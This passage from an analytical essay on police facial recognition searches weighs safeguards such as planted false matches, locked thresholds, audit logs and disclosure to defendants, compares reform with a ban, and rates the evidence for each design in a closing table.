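Planting false matches could also keep reviewers alert. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment in which people missed nearly half of the mismatched faces when 10% of the pairs were mismatched, and a quarter when half were. In London, only about 0.5% of live alerts were false in 2024–25. To raise that share to half, the police would have had to plant roughly one false alert for every real one, and cancel each planted alert before an officer stopped anyone. That is probably unrealistic on the street,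 though it might work in training.

In searches after a crime, reviewers already see many wrong candidates, so the main benefit of planting false matches would be to measure how often reviewers accept them. If reviewers accepted 20 of 100 planted false matches, their true error rate would probably be between 13% and 29%. Most forces have no estimate of this rate, so even a rough one would be useful.

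Stewart and Kukucka suggest a version that works within a single list. The system would add fillers, which are faces of people who cannot have committed the crime, for example because they had already died. Picking a filler would expose an error. If half the faces on a list were fillers and every face looked equally like the probe, about half of all wrong picks would land on a filler. Fillers who look similar enough would be hard to find, because a database of the dead would be much smaller than a national police database. Its closest lookalikes would be less convincing, and reviewers would avoid them too easily.

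### Software whose mistakes people can catch

In an experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, how well people caught errors varied from one algorithm to another. They argue that buyers, who usually compare algorithms by accuracy alone, should also consider this difference. They point out that the international standards for testing biometric systems do not measure it.

The idea is sensible, but the evidence for ranking products is still weak. One of the four algorithms had the highest rate of wrong acceptances at all three levels of difficulty, which suggests a real difference. Another ranked third at the lowest level and tied for first at the highest. With so few pairs per algorithm, such changes may only reflect which faces were in the test.

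A buyer would also have to consider how many false matches each algorithm makes. Suppose that one algorithm makes 100 false matches and reviewers accept 17% of them, while another makes 50 and reviewers accept 29%. Reviewers would accept 17 false matches from the first and 14 or 15 from the second, so the second is safer even though its errors are more deceptive.

### Keeping users within the limits

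The remedies so far depend on users wanting the right answer. Someone who has searched with an edited picture, or who badly wants a lead, may follow every step of the review and still get a worthless result. Preventing this requires controls that users cannot easily bypass.

West Yorkshire Police already use software that refuses poor images. Their results in Leeds are encouraging, but without a comparison group they do not show how many errors the filter prevented. Such a filter can reject a blurred still, but it cannot detect that someone has substituted a sharp photograph of Woody Harrelson. To catch the substitution, the system would have to require the original file and keep it beside any edited version, so that the reviewer could see both.

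Some systems also prevent individual users from changing the threshold. One chief constable sets the threshold for the Police National Database on behalf of all British forces. This stops a detective from lowering it for a particular case, but it did not stop the police chiefs from abandoning the higher threshold after a month. A threshold is more likely to stay in place if whoever controls it gains nothing from extra leads. The British government's planned watchdog could play this role, but the announced plan does not give it control of thresholds.

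Logs help only if they are complete and an outsider reads them. British inspectors found gaps in the records of searches, and French inspectors could not count the illegal searches. Software could automatically record the uploaded image, the threshold, every candidate and the reviewer's answer. Someone would still have to add the outcome of each lead, because nobody can calculate an error rate without it.

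Disclosure would give judges and defendants the probe image, the full candidate list and the scores. In Alain Vizcay Osorio's case, a judge who saw the full list would have known that the software had also pointed to another man, and might have refused to order an arrest. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give Francisco Arteaga, a robbery defendant, details of the search that had identified him, but many defendants in the United States never learn that there was a search. Disclosure at trial comes too late for people like Angela Lipps, who spent months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges. A judge needs the information with the warrant application, along with a plain explanation that a similarity score is not a probability.

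Since 2024, Detroit has required independent evidence before a photo array. The rule protects against a resemblance that would fool the software, the reviewer and the witness alike, which no improvement in face comparison can do. The reasoning is strong, but nobody has yet published figures on how many wrongful arrests the rule has prevented or how many offenders have gone free because of it.

### Reform or a ban?

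People who want to keep these searches can argue that police could measure and reduce the errors. The best algorithms are extremely accurate on good photographs, and blind checks and better selection are affordable. Banning the searches would leave some victims without justice, and it would not end wrongful arrests, because police would go back to witnesses and informants, who also make mistakes. London's live alerts suggest that false matches can be rare when a tool is run well. The strongest argument for reform is that a search followed by independent evidence may be safer for innocent people than a witness's memory alone.

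Supporters of a ban can accept all of this and still doubt that the safeguards will last. Police benefit from leads and usually run the safeguards that limit them, as the fate of the higher British threshold shows. On this view, a promise of better review mainly makes a risky tool easier to adopt, and innocent people are harmed until review improves. This is the strongest argument for a ban because better laboratory results can't show whether police will keep the safeguards in place.

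Some opponents object that the police should not be able to identify everyone who walks down a street, however accurately they do it. Better review does not address that objection, and a perfect system would strengthen it.

A ban can fail in the same way as a safeguard. Police in some American cities that prohibit face recognition have asked outside forces to run searches for them, and French officers have ignored the threat of prison. But a ban is easier to enforce than a rule about image quality, because any search an auditor finds is a violation. Narrower bans would keep some of that advantage. A ban on searching with sketches, composites and lookalikes would probably lose few good leads, since such searches rarely find the right person.

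Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether police will keep a safeguard that leaves them with fewer leads. Detroit's court-enforced settlement tests this, because the department cannot drop the rules on its own before 2028. The table rates the evidence that each design reduces the failure it targets in face searches.

| Design | Failure it targets | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hide biographies | Irrelevant facts sway the comparison | Moderate; experiments show the harm |
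| Hide scores | Deference to the software | Mixed; clear scores sometimes help |
| Shuffle the list | Errors cluster at the top | Moderate for the harm, from fingerprints; weak for the remedy |
| Describe the probe first | The candidate's face changes how the reviewer reads the probe | Weak; a strong case history but little testing |
| Combine separate judgments | The reviewer repeats the software's answer | Good in laboratory tests, if both are similarly accurate |
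| Blind second reviewer | The second check repeats the first | Moderate, from fingerprints and firearms |
| Select reviewers by ability | Poor face matching | Moderate; tested on students |
| Plant known false matches | Inattention and unknown error rates | Indirect for alertness; sound for measurement |
| Choose software with catchable errors | Lookalikes that fool people | Weak; one small set of faces |
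| Refuse poor images | Unsuitable probes | In use; no measured effect on wrongful arrests |
| Lock thresholds | Floods of false matches | Strong that higher thresholds work; weak that locks last |
| Audit logs from outside | Hidden misuse | In partial use; records are often incomplete |
| Disclose the search | Judges and defendants cannot challenge a match | Case histories only |
| Independent evidence before a photo array | Witnesses repeat the software's error | Strong reasoning; in use in Detroit, results unknown |
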